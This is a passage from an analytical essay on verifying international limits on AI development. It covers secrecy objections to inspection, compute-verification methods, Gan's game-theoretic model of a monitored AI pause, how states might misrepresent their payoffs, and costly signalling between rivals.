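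A government could try to get more in return for accepting inspections by claiming that it will soon make all the advanced chips it needs. Others could partly check this claim, because chip production depends on a few suppliers of specialised equipment. The claim would also make it harder for the government to insist that only a large supply of foreign chips would persuade it to admit inspectors. Claiming to be close to superintelligence is also risky, because MIRI's proposal provides for sanctions, and eventually sabotage, against anyone who credibly moves towards it.

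Chips are also an awkward concession to offer because they make the recipient better able to race. In Spaniel's model, the benefits A gives B don't help B build weapons. If A gave B chips that B could use freely, each shipment would increase B's threat and the concessions B could demand. Supervised clusters avoid much of this problem because the supplier can see how members use the chips and can withdraw access.

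But that solution creates a problem for an honest buyer. In a summary of his book manuscript, Spaniel explains that a state that expects to lose its ability to build weapons can't rely on future payments, because its rival will have no reason to continue them. A country that gave up its own chips for rented computing power would be in the same position. It might therefore insist on large payments in advance, or on keeping some chips of its own. The other side could see either demand as preparation for a breakout.

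### When secrecy is a real reason to refuse

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation of why governments refuse inspections even when they want arms control. An inspector who looks for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack a base or how weak its defences are. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

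In their model, state B promises not to arm and state A monitors it. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 20 units more to B than the breakdown that would follow if A caught it cheating. An attempt to arm in secret lowers B's payoff by 1 unit and has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. Success is worth 100 units more to B than a breakdown. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *t*.

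The value of cheating for one period is then −1 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (1 − *t*) × 20, or 27 − 18*t*. B complies if this is no more than 20, so A needs a detection rate of at least 39 per cent. If the chance of success were 20 per cent and nothing else changed, A would need a detection rate of 94 per cent.

In general, if later periods count as much as the present one, B complies when

[λ + (1 − λ)*t*]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*,

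where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds, *S* is what B loses if the deal breaks down, *G* is the value of success compared with a breakdown, and *k* is the cost of trying. This is the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies can meet it, the parties need no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman call the result a closed deal. A deal with inspections is an open one.

The security requirement puts an upper limit on inspection. Suppose A can get at most 50 units from the deal without driving B out of it. The information A can collect from outside gives it a detection rate of 20 per cent, and with only that information it would get 30 units by attacking or arming. If every further 10 percentage points of detection add 5 units to the value of an attack, A will keep the deal up to a detection rate of 60 per cent, and any rate from 39 to 60 per cent would work. But if they add 15 units,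 A would break the deal once the rate passed 33 per cent, and no rate would satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman prove that without this security problem, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the parties could raise the level of inspection until neither would gain by cheating.

### Evidence from the archives

Countries concluded treaties limiting their navies between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so each navy could count its rivals' ships without visiting their yards. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be turned to military use, and talks on limiting these forces failed. Britain opposed the necessary inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. A naval minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard",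 since France might then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

A proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964, when neither superpower could check it without inspections. Satellites later made a deal possible. The SALT I talks succeeded by limiting silos and submarines, which satellites could see, rather than the missiles inside them.

Iraq is the most troubling case in the paper. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that hid weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

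They underestimated how often an innocent government would refuse. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a state is cheating at 20 per cent, and believes that 90 per cent of cheating states would refuse full inspection. If only 10 per cent of innocent states would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 69 per cent. But if 60 per cent of innocent states would refuse because inspectors might help overthrow their leaders, a refusal raises it to only 27 per cent.

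For its part, Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and it had concealed most of its biological weapons work until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the security problem, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, since Washington might have wanted regime change anyway.

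Coe and Vaynman's evidence is strongest where it comes from private records. A government that invents a secrecy concern to mislead its rivals has little reason to repeat it in a confidential cabinet paper, so the British papers and the Iraqi recordings suggest that the fear of inspections was real. Coe and Vaynman selected a few cases, so it is hard to say how often secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control. However, they estimate that the arms races in those cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

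Offering a narrower inspection can help show whether a government that refuses inspection is protecting a real secret or using secrecy as a pretext. If the secret is real, the government should welcome the offer; otherwise it has to find another objection. In the missile talks, the United States wanted to check a Soviet factory that had made the banned SS-20 and would go on making a permitted missile, the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. American engineers devised a sensor for the factory gate that could distinguish the two missiles without revealing the SS-25's other details, and Moscow agreed to it.

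### Checking computations without seeing them

The problem seems likely to be severe for limits on AI. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive when a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one, and are more dangerous when other secrets are kept nearby. A forbidden training run may use the same chips as an ordinary commercial service, in a building full of company secrets and perhaps government ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states don't want to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology in order to control its military ones.

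One answer is to let machines do the checking and report only the result. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a scheme in which a data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each computation, a short string of characters that fixes what the data were without revealing them. The owner later supplies the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there confirms that the data match the commitment, tests whether the computation followed the agreed rules, and tells the other side only whether it passed.

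Such a scheme could check how a developer trained a model or what its declared chips were doing, but it would not find undeclared chips. It would weaken the objection that verification must expose code, data and model weights. Some leading chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run a test they have both reviewed without seeing each other's data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned in June 2025 that this feature probably can't withstand every attack by a state.

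Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computations, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about rules for AI-enabled weapons. They thought separate monitoring devices, such as equipment attached to a data centre's network, might be ready within months of focused work. The UN board mentions power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering. These could show how much energy chips use and how they communicate, but not what they are computing. Such devices would make it harder to argue that verification must wait for a new generation of chips.

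### Building the rules into the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding to each AI chip a small processor that could prove how the chip had been used or prevent uses that break agreed rules. A government could then rely on the hardware in its rival's chips to verify or enforce compliance between inspections.

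A country would first have to trust the verification hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same chip, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They also propose detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in every 1,000 would give a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. These measures would weaken the objection that a country can't accept verification hardware from its rival, since each side would help make and test it.

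Experts disagree widely about whether or when such hardware could be ready. The UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to its being impossible. Even after a design succeeded, the new chips would take years to replace a meaningful share of those in use. A government that refuses to discuss limits until the hardware is perfect may therefore be postponing those limits indefinitely, whether or not it intends to.

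### Inspectors inside AI companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that a slowdown does not have to wait for any of this. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. Unlike the evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit, these inspectors would answer to a rival power. They could question employees, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they could not change anything.

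Inspectors with this access could check limits that are hard to verify from outside. For example, they could see which jobs use the most computing power and whether those jobs are research into better AI. They could also see which skills a company's training data are meant to improve and how long its AI agents work without supervision.

The proposal needs no new inventions, because the companies already keep most of the necessary records. That makes it much harder to argue that no one can yet verify a slowdown. Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They say human inspectors can start work comparatively quickly but may be unreliable and create security risks, so an agreement shouldn't depend on them alone. Inspectors in known companies also can't find secret projects elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja would look for these by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the declared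 chips, and by checking satellite images and data on electricity use.

Secrecy is the obvious objection to inviting a rival's inspectors into the country's most valuable companies. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal these companies' secrets by hacking them or recruiting their employees, so inspectors would reveal little more. If so, inspection would be much less dangerous by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, because the danger comes from the additional advantage it gives the other side. But inspectors would have permanent access to everything, which occasional theft doesn't provide. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying can give a state reliable, continuing knowledge of what its rival's data centres are computing. If they are right, whole-lab inspection would reveal a lot that spying doesn't, and a refusal on grounds of secrecy could well be honest.

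| Method | What it could check | Readiness | Objection it would weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing and a neutral data centre | Whether declared computations followed the rules | Partly available; the full system needs years of work | Verification would expose code and data |
| Power and network monitors | Energy use and communication between chips | Possibly months of focused work | Verification must wait for new chips |
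| Hardware guarantees | How a chip has been used, and whether it can break the rules | Estimates range from two years to never | We can't trust a rival's hardware |
| Whole-lab inspection | Research, training and the use of AI agents | Needs political consent but no new technology | Nobody can verify a slowdown yet |

Governments can weaken the secrecy objection before any talks begin. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections would reveal less. A government that ignores this advice will have an honest but avoidable reason to refuse inspectors.

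Any government that proposes whole-lab inspection should first ask its own security agencies whether they could accept it at home. An American administration that made the offer only to embarrass Beijing might find, as Reagan's did, that its own officials were the first to object. A Chinese government would run a similar risk if it made the offer only to embarrass Washington. An offer of wider access would be much easier to believe if each government had already agreed to admit the other's inspectors to one company.

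## How much checking a pause needs, and what hidden motives do to the price

A government that accepts inspection in principle still has to decide how much of it to pay for. Too little would let its rival cheat safely, and too much could cost more than the agreement is worth. Gan's model of an AI pause, from November 2026, calculates both limits for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. It assumes that each country knows exactly what the other wants. Dropping that assumption shows how much a false claim can add to the price of a pause.

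### Four payoffs and the order of moves

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (cooperation) | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and the rival never answers (breakout) | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

To get these figures, Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of strategic control at 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out and takes it all. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out the value of survival and control but not these deductions, so only that value is multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. A breakout is therefore worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The order of the payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

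The game runs as follows:

1. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, the average number of findings per month that would expose a secret violation.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
3. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance, at 27 units for each monthly finding.
4. Both countries choose at the same moment whether to pause or to advance in secret.
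5. If only one advances, a finding may reach the other within its response window, the time in which it can still usefully answer. It then decides whether to restart its own programme or go on waiting.

Restarting pays 1.0 and waiting pays 0.6, so the threat to restart is believable.

### What deters, and what the parties will pay

Findings arrive at random. If the monitoring intensity is *m* and the response window is *w* months, a breakout escapes notice with probability e^(−*mw*). The cheater then gets 3.2, and otherwise it falls back to the race and gets 1.0. It does at least as well by complying when

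e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or *m* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*.

The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so the rate of findings needed for deterrence (the deterrence bound) is 0.0319 a month, or one every 31 months on average.

The participation bound comes from the bill. A country signs only if 2.5 − 27*m* is at least the 1.0 it would get by racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible when the first bound is no higher than the second:

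ln[(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*C* − *R*)] ÷ *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*) ÷ *η*,

where *T*, *C* and *R* are the payoffs from breakout, cooperation and racing, and *η* is the price of monitoring. If the countries differ, the stricter figure applies on each side. With these numbers, the two bounds meet when the window is 6.89 months. Below that, deterring a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

At the start, each country pays 0.86 for monitoring and still keeps 1.64. But the monitoring would catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time. Even if both countries paid as much as they were willing to, a breakout would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take 0.192 findings a month, more than three times what either would pay for. The pause holds because breaking it is only moderately tempting, so it matters a lot whether a party is hiding a stronger temptation.

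Nobody knows how hard it would be to produce a finding every 31 months. Baker and colleagues list possible sources, including satellite images, suppliers' records and social media posts. Scher and Thiergart add spies, whistleblowers and the power grid. They estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 130 megawatts, but note that a reactor like those on aircraft carriers might supply that much off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after tracing, and say that nobody can fully rule out a hidden site with 100,000. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), an underwater data centre might run unnoticed, but satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would be more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance. A finding then would be especially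 useful because it could come before the secret advance began.

### Why the window shrinks

In the model, the follower's response window is the time it would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped, minus any delay before the leader restarts. Gan assumes that catching up takes 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag, because much of a follower's progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

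Suppose the follower's own research produces 1 unit of progress a month and copying initially adds 3.9. At that combined rate of 4.9 units a month, a six-month lag is 6 × 4.9 = 29.4 units. In a simplified version of the model, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ* months, where *u* is the initial ratio of progress from copying to progress from its own research, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. Here *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 3.9 ÷ 29.4 = 0.133, so the follower catches up in 12 months.

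Both countries keep buying chips during the pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that cheats late in the pause has the same distance to cover as one that cheats early, but covers it faster.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
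| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than pay. That point would come at month 14.8 if the leader needed a month to restart, or at month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six.

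Halving the price of monitoring would extend the limit to month 31.8. Another remedy is to commit both sides to the same safety research and verify it along with the pause. In Gan's illustration, this cuts the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes the pause worth more to both sides and keeps it going until month 25.5.

These limits are shorter than some proposed pauses. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* calls accumulated chips "dry tinder" because they would speed up any race that followed a breakdown. The plan would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each owner would destroy its own chips rather than let its neighbouring rival seize them. That might help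 after an open breakdown, but it does nothing about chips a government has hidden at home.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement would be possible at the original price, but an agreement could at least begin at half that price.

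If the two were also equal in capability, any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead, so a pause could work only if a small lead was of little use. Gan finds that the pause could last until month 12.4 if a cheater needed a 12-month lead to win, but could not start at all if a six-month lead was enough.

The size of the gap between leader and follower also matters in an older model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology. When the prize for coming first is large, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

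A leader can improve its bargaining position by claiming that it would win most of the control in an open race. But a follower that believes the claim expects less from a pause and has more to gain by breaking it. If both sides think the leader would take 55 per cent of the control instead of half, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it moves to month 2.9.

### Signing in order to cheat

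The next examples use the formulas in Gan's paper but do not appear in it. Suppose the follower privately puts the catastrophe risk of a lone advance at 12 per cent, but tells the leader it agrees that the risk is 20 per cent. A breakout is then worth 0.88 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.6 to the follower instead of 3.2. The leader believes the follower and proposes the original 0.0319 findings a month.

| The follower's choice | Its expected payoff |
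|---|---|
| Refuse and race | 1.00 |
| Sign and comply | 2.5 − 0.86 = 1.64 |
| Sign and cheat | 0.68 × 3.6 + 0.32 × 1.0 − 0.86 = 1.91 |

The follower lies only about how much it would gain by breaking the pause, then signs the agreement and cheats. The leader pays for the monitoring and pauses, and its expected payoff is −0.13, compared with 1.0 without any agreement.

Deterring this follower takes about 0.046 findings a month at the start (ln(2.6 ÷ 1.5) ÷ 12). Both countries would still accept that much checking, so a pause remains possible. But it now needs a window of at least 9.9 months, and the follower's window falls below that at about month 7. A difference of eight percentage points in one private estimate therefore shortens the time in which a pause is possible by nearly a year.

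Honest followers lose out too. If the leader insists on 0.046 findings a month because it can't tell honest followers from tempted ones, each country keeps 1.26 instead of 1.64. For a leader certain to keep its own promise, the extra monitoring is worthwhile once the chance of facing a tempted follower exceeds about 21 per cent. But a leader that might cheat gains exactly as much from cheating as from complying at the minimum intensity, so the slightest suspicion of the follower is enough to make it race.

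The leader can't identify a tempted follower by proposing heavier monitoring, because tempted and untempted followers would both accept it. Both would also prefer lighter monitoring, which is cheaper. Heavier monitoring works without revealing anyone's motives, because it makes complying the best choice even for a tempted follower.

| Follower's private estimate of the risk of a lone advance | Value of a breakout to it | Findings a month needed to deter it at the start | When the pause stops being worth its price |
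|---|---|---|---|
| 34% or more | 2.5 or less | None | Its temptation sets no limit |
| 20% | 3.2 | 0.0319 | Month 18.9 |
| 12% | 3.6 | 0.0458 | About month 7 |

Placing a high value on control has a similar effect. If the follower secretly valued control at 6 instead of 4, the pause would fail before month 6, even though the follower would also gain more from cooperation.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has almost no monitoring and no inspections, then expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that the work took place in closed cities that most maps left out. This doesn't prove that Soviet leaders signed the treaty intending to expand the programme, but the treaty gave them little reason to stop.

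### Claiming that checks cost too much

A party can also lie to make a workable agreement look impossible. Suppose the follower's true price of monitoring is 27, like the leader's, but the follower claims it is 54. Monitoring at the start of the pause would then appear to cost the follower 1.72 and leave it with 0.78, less than the 1.0 it would get by racing. If the claim were true, no pause would be possible at any date.

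Gan's game ends there because it has no side payments. In real talks, the follower could ask for compensation. The leader expects to gain 0.64 from the pause and the follower appears to lose 0.22, so their apparent joint gain is about 0.41. If they split that equally, the leader gives the follower 0.43.

| | Follower gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Follower claims double the cost and receives compensation | 2.07 | 1.21 |
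| Follower claims more than about 67 | 1.00 (no deal) | 1.00 (no deal) |

This is feigned reluctance, and it carries the usual risk of asking for too much. Its advantage over the other lie is that the follower intends to keep the pause, so inspectors will never find a violation.

The leader's best reply is to offer to pay the actual bills, or to supply the equipment and staff. A follower with genuinely high costs should be happy with that. One that has claimed double its real costs would lose the profit, and will probably ask for cash instead. Outside estimates also help. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, put its initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the increase in the cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent. It would be hard to argue that a sum like that ruled out an agreement between superpowers. A government could more plausibly object that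 inspectors might learn its secrets, a drawback that Gan leaves out and that would not appear on any bill.

### Sounding too frightened to respond

Deterrence depends on the victim of a breakout restarting its own development, and a government that feared the race enough would not do so. With the payoffs above, a country that put the risk of catastrophe from a race at more than 53 per cent would do better to keep waiting, even after catching its rival. Its rival could then break out without fear of a response.

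Gan finds this problem in a version of the game that uses the underlying scenario's own risks, where an immediate race leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At first, no amount of monitoring can sustain the agreement, because it takes 6.1 months of safety research to make a race survivable enough for the leader to threaten one.

A government that sincerely wants a pause may therefore have to sound more willing to race than it is. The tempted follower has the opposite incentive and exaggerates its fear, which makes public statements even harder to interpret.

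### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control, and the dates depend heavily on such choices. If full-speed development carried a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of the scenario's 75 per cent, the pause would be worth so little that the parties would stop paying for it after 0.1 months at the original price. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it appears in every variant that has a window at all.

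The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a false alarm could restart the race needlessly, and a government that wanted to leave the pause could invent one. The game covers a single review period, so it leaves out reputation and renewal, which might make cooperation easier. Even where a pause is possible, the model does not guarantee one, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

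In the model, overtaking the paused leader counts as a victory in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. If only reaching that milestone first matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a Plan A co-author reports a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, and puts the overall risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20 per cent. A different colleague estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or badly degrade within ten years. These are personal judgements, and *additional research for plan a* says the team remains substantially uncertain about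 covert projects. Still, the estimates suggest that negotiators should worry at least as much about a deal openly breaking down as about secret cheating.

### When the secret is how strong a party is

A country may also hide how capable it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state can make its work safer, but doing so slows it down. They compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public.

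Openness about capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the follower has little hope and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing, but states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. In the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the race, the leader's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by a measure of how much the states would hate to lose to each other. If that measure is 0.9, the leader is completely safe at a gap of 0.9, but at a gap of 0.09 its safety is only 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. Averaged over all possible gaps, openness makes the race safer unless small leads are very decisive.

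One of the paper's historical cases is a bluff that failed. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, and each has other possible explanations, but the missile race is a fair warning to any government that exaggerates its AI progress to get better terms.

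This means that if talks on a pause collapse, inspections that showed two countries to be nearly level may leave them in a more dangerous race than before. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), however, argues that full information speeds up a coordinated stand-down as much as it does a breakout. That argument assumes a publicly visible fund designed to bring about the stand-down, and no such fund exists yet.

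### Changing the payoffs

All these calculations start from a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that this is the wrong game and change the payoffs in three steps.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
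| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers include nuclear instability, since AI might help one side find the other's submarines. It is doubtful that the leader could dominate, because a rival that falls behind can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. By the last row, the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game.

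These numbers come from reasoning rather than measurement, and only their order matters. In Gan's terms, the argument succeeds with any government that puts the risk of a lone advance above 34 per cent, because a breakout is then worth less to it than a pause, but fails with one that puts it at 12 per cent. Persuading a rival that the race is dangerous even for the winner could therefore do more for a pause than better satellites, but the rival can easily pretend to be persuaded.

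Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want enforcement, which would make getting caught worse for a cheater. In the model, a cheater that gets caught returns to the race and its payoff of 1.0. If sanctions reduced that payoff to zero, the original follower would comply as long as its window was at least 4.4 months, which would extend the pause from month 18.9 to about month 30. Even the follower with the hidden temptation would comply until about month 20. A penalty of one unit would therefore more than offset the lie's effect on the pause, provided that the other country was willing to impose it.

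Sabotage is a harsher penalty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that rivals deter each other by threatening to disable any project that aims at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but would not last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let a country advance without large data centres that a rival can find and attack. They also warn that if data centres became hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be missile strikes, and a government might strike a site it had wrongly identified.

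## How a party can prove that it means it

A pretender can make the same statements as a sincere party, but some actions, called costly signals, require too much sacrifice for a pretender to imitate. The sacrifice must be greater than what an insincere party would gain by being believed, but smaller than what a sincere party would gain.

Suppose a developer asks to join a pause. If the other developers believe it, a sincere developer gains 10 units of benefit from a lasting pause, while a pretender gains 6 from a few months of secret progress. The others could first ask the newcomer to give up 8 units, for example by cancelling a finished product. A sincere developer would still come out 2 units ahead, but a pretender would lose 2 and refuse. Both would accept a sacrifice of 5 units, and neither would accept one of 11.

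If secret progress were worth 15 units, any equal burden on both parties that was large enough to deter the pretender would also deter the sincere developer. The other parties would then need to request something that burdens a pretender more than a sincere party. A sincere developer might lose 3 units to the inconvenience of admitting inspectors, while a pretender might lose 20 because the inspectors would probably find its secret project.

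### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it pays for something up front, such as mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters will remember. A developer sinks a cost by cancelling a product, and ties its hands by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for leaving a pause.

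Money a party has already spent, a sunk cost, can reveal what the party wants, but it doesn't affect what the party does next because the money is already gone. A party that ties its hands makes itself worse off if it breaks a promise, but loses nothing if it keeps it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. He acknowledges that the logic ruling out bluffs in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

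*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of costly signal. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the party does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the party recovers some or all of them if it keeps its word. For example, bomb shelters are expensive to build, but they reduce the harm a state suffers if it carries out its threat to fight. A refundable deposit could work the same way for a promise to pause.

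Quek had 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory, then rate how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The threat cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Tied hands | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Instalment | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Reducible | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

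A low cost made the threat more credible only when the country could recover that cost. The table is better for comparing costs within a row than for comparing rows, because the wording probably affected the answers. The threats that carried no cost should all have been equally believable, yet their ratings ranged from 3.1 to 4.5. The experiment tested only threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently.

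### Small, risky first steps

Two parties that distrust each other can start with a small act of cooperation. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are willing to take more risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. He applies the theory to Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

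Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of Kydd's model in which two parties meet twice. At each meeting, both decide at the same time whether to cooperate. A sincere party has the preferences of the assurance game, and a hostile one has those of the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | It cooperates alone | Neither cooperates |
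|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere party | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hostile party | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

These are the payoffs at the second meeting. The payoffs at the first meeting are the same numbers multiplied by a factor that sets the stakes. Suppose each party thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is sincere. Suppose also that sincere parties cooperate at the first meeting, hostile ones don't, and a sincere party cooperates at the second meeting only if the other party cooperated at the first. The table shows a party's expected total payoff from each opening move.

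| Stakes of the first meeting | Sincere party cooperates | Sincere party holds back | Hostile party cooperates | Hostile party doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

Cooperating proves that a party is sincere when the stakes are 1, because only a sincere party would do it. When the stakes are 0.4, a hostile party does better by cooperating at first and exploiting the other side later. When they are 3, even a sincere party won't take the risk of cooperating.

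If the initial chance *t* that the other side is sincere is below one half, the first meeting separates sincere from insincere parties when its stakes are between 2*t* and 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*). For a one in three chance, this range runs from 0.67 to 2. Suitable stakes always exist, which is why Kydd argued that sincere states can reassure each other however little trust they start with. But at a 10 per cent chance, the range runs only from 0.20 to 0.25. Governments can't measure the stakes of an arms agreement that precisely, so in practice sincere states that deeply distrust each other may still fail to reassure each other.

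Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money. The share of cooperative opening moves that came from sincere players was below 60 per cent when the first stakes were a fifth of the later ones, and nearly 85 per cent when the first stakes were double the later ones. As Kydd predicted, sincere pairs cooperated most often at the second meeting when the first stakes were intermediate. But even then, 60 to 80 per cent of sincere pairs failed to cooperate when players had only a one in three chance of meeting a sincere partner.

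### Promising not to abuse a decisive lead

The hardest promise to make credible is one that a party will have to keep after it has become too strong for anyone to punish. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what happens if a rival fears that the United States will use powerful AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way on everything and stay on top indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared one might attack first. Their model has two states:

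1. Chance makes state A restrained or aggressive. Only A knows which, but both states know the odds.
2. A chooses how large a signal of restraint to send.
3. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side *c*.
4. If B doesn't attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate B.

If A leaves B alone, both get 0. If A dominates B, B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*. An aggressive A gains *V*<sub>D</sub>, and a restrained A gains nothing. In the example below, *c* is 10, *V*<sub>B</sub> is 50 and *V*<sub>D</sub> is 30.

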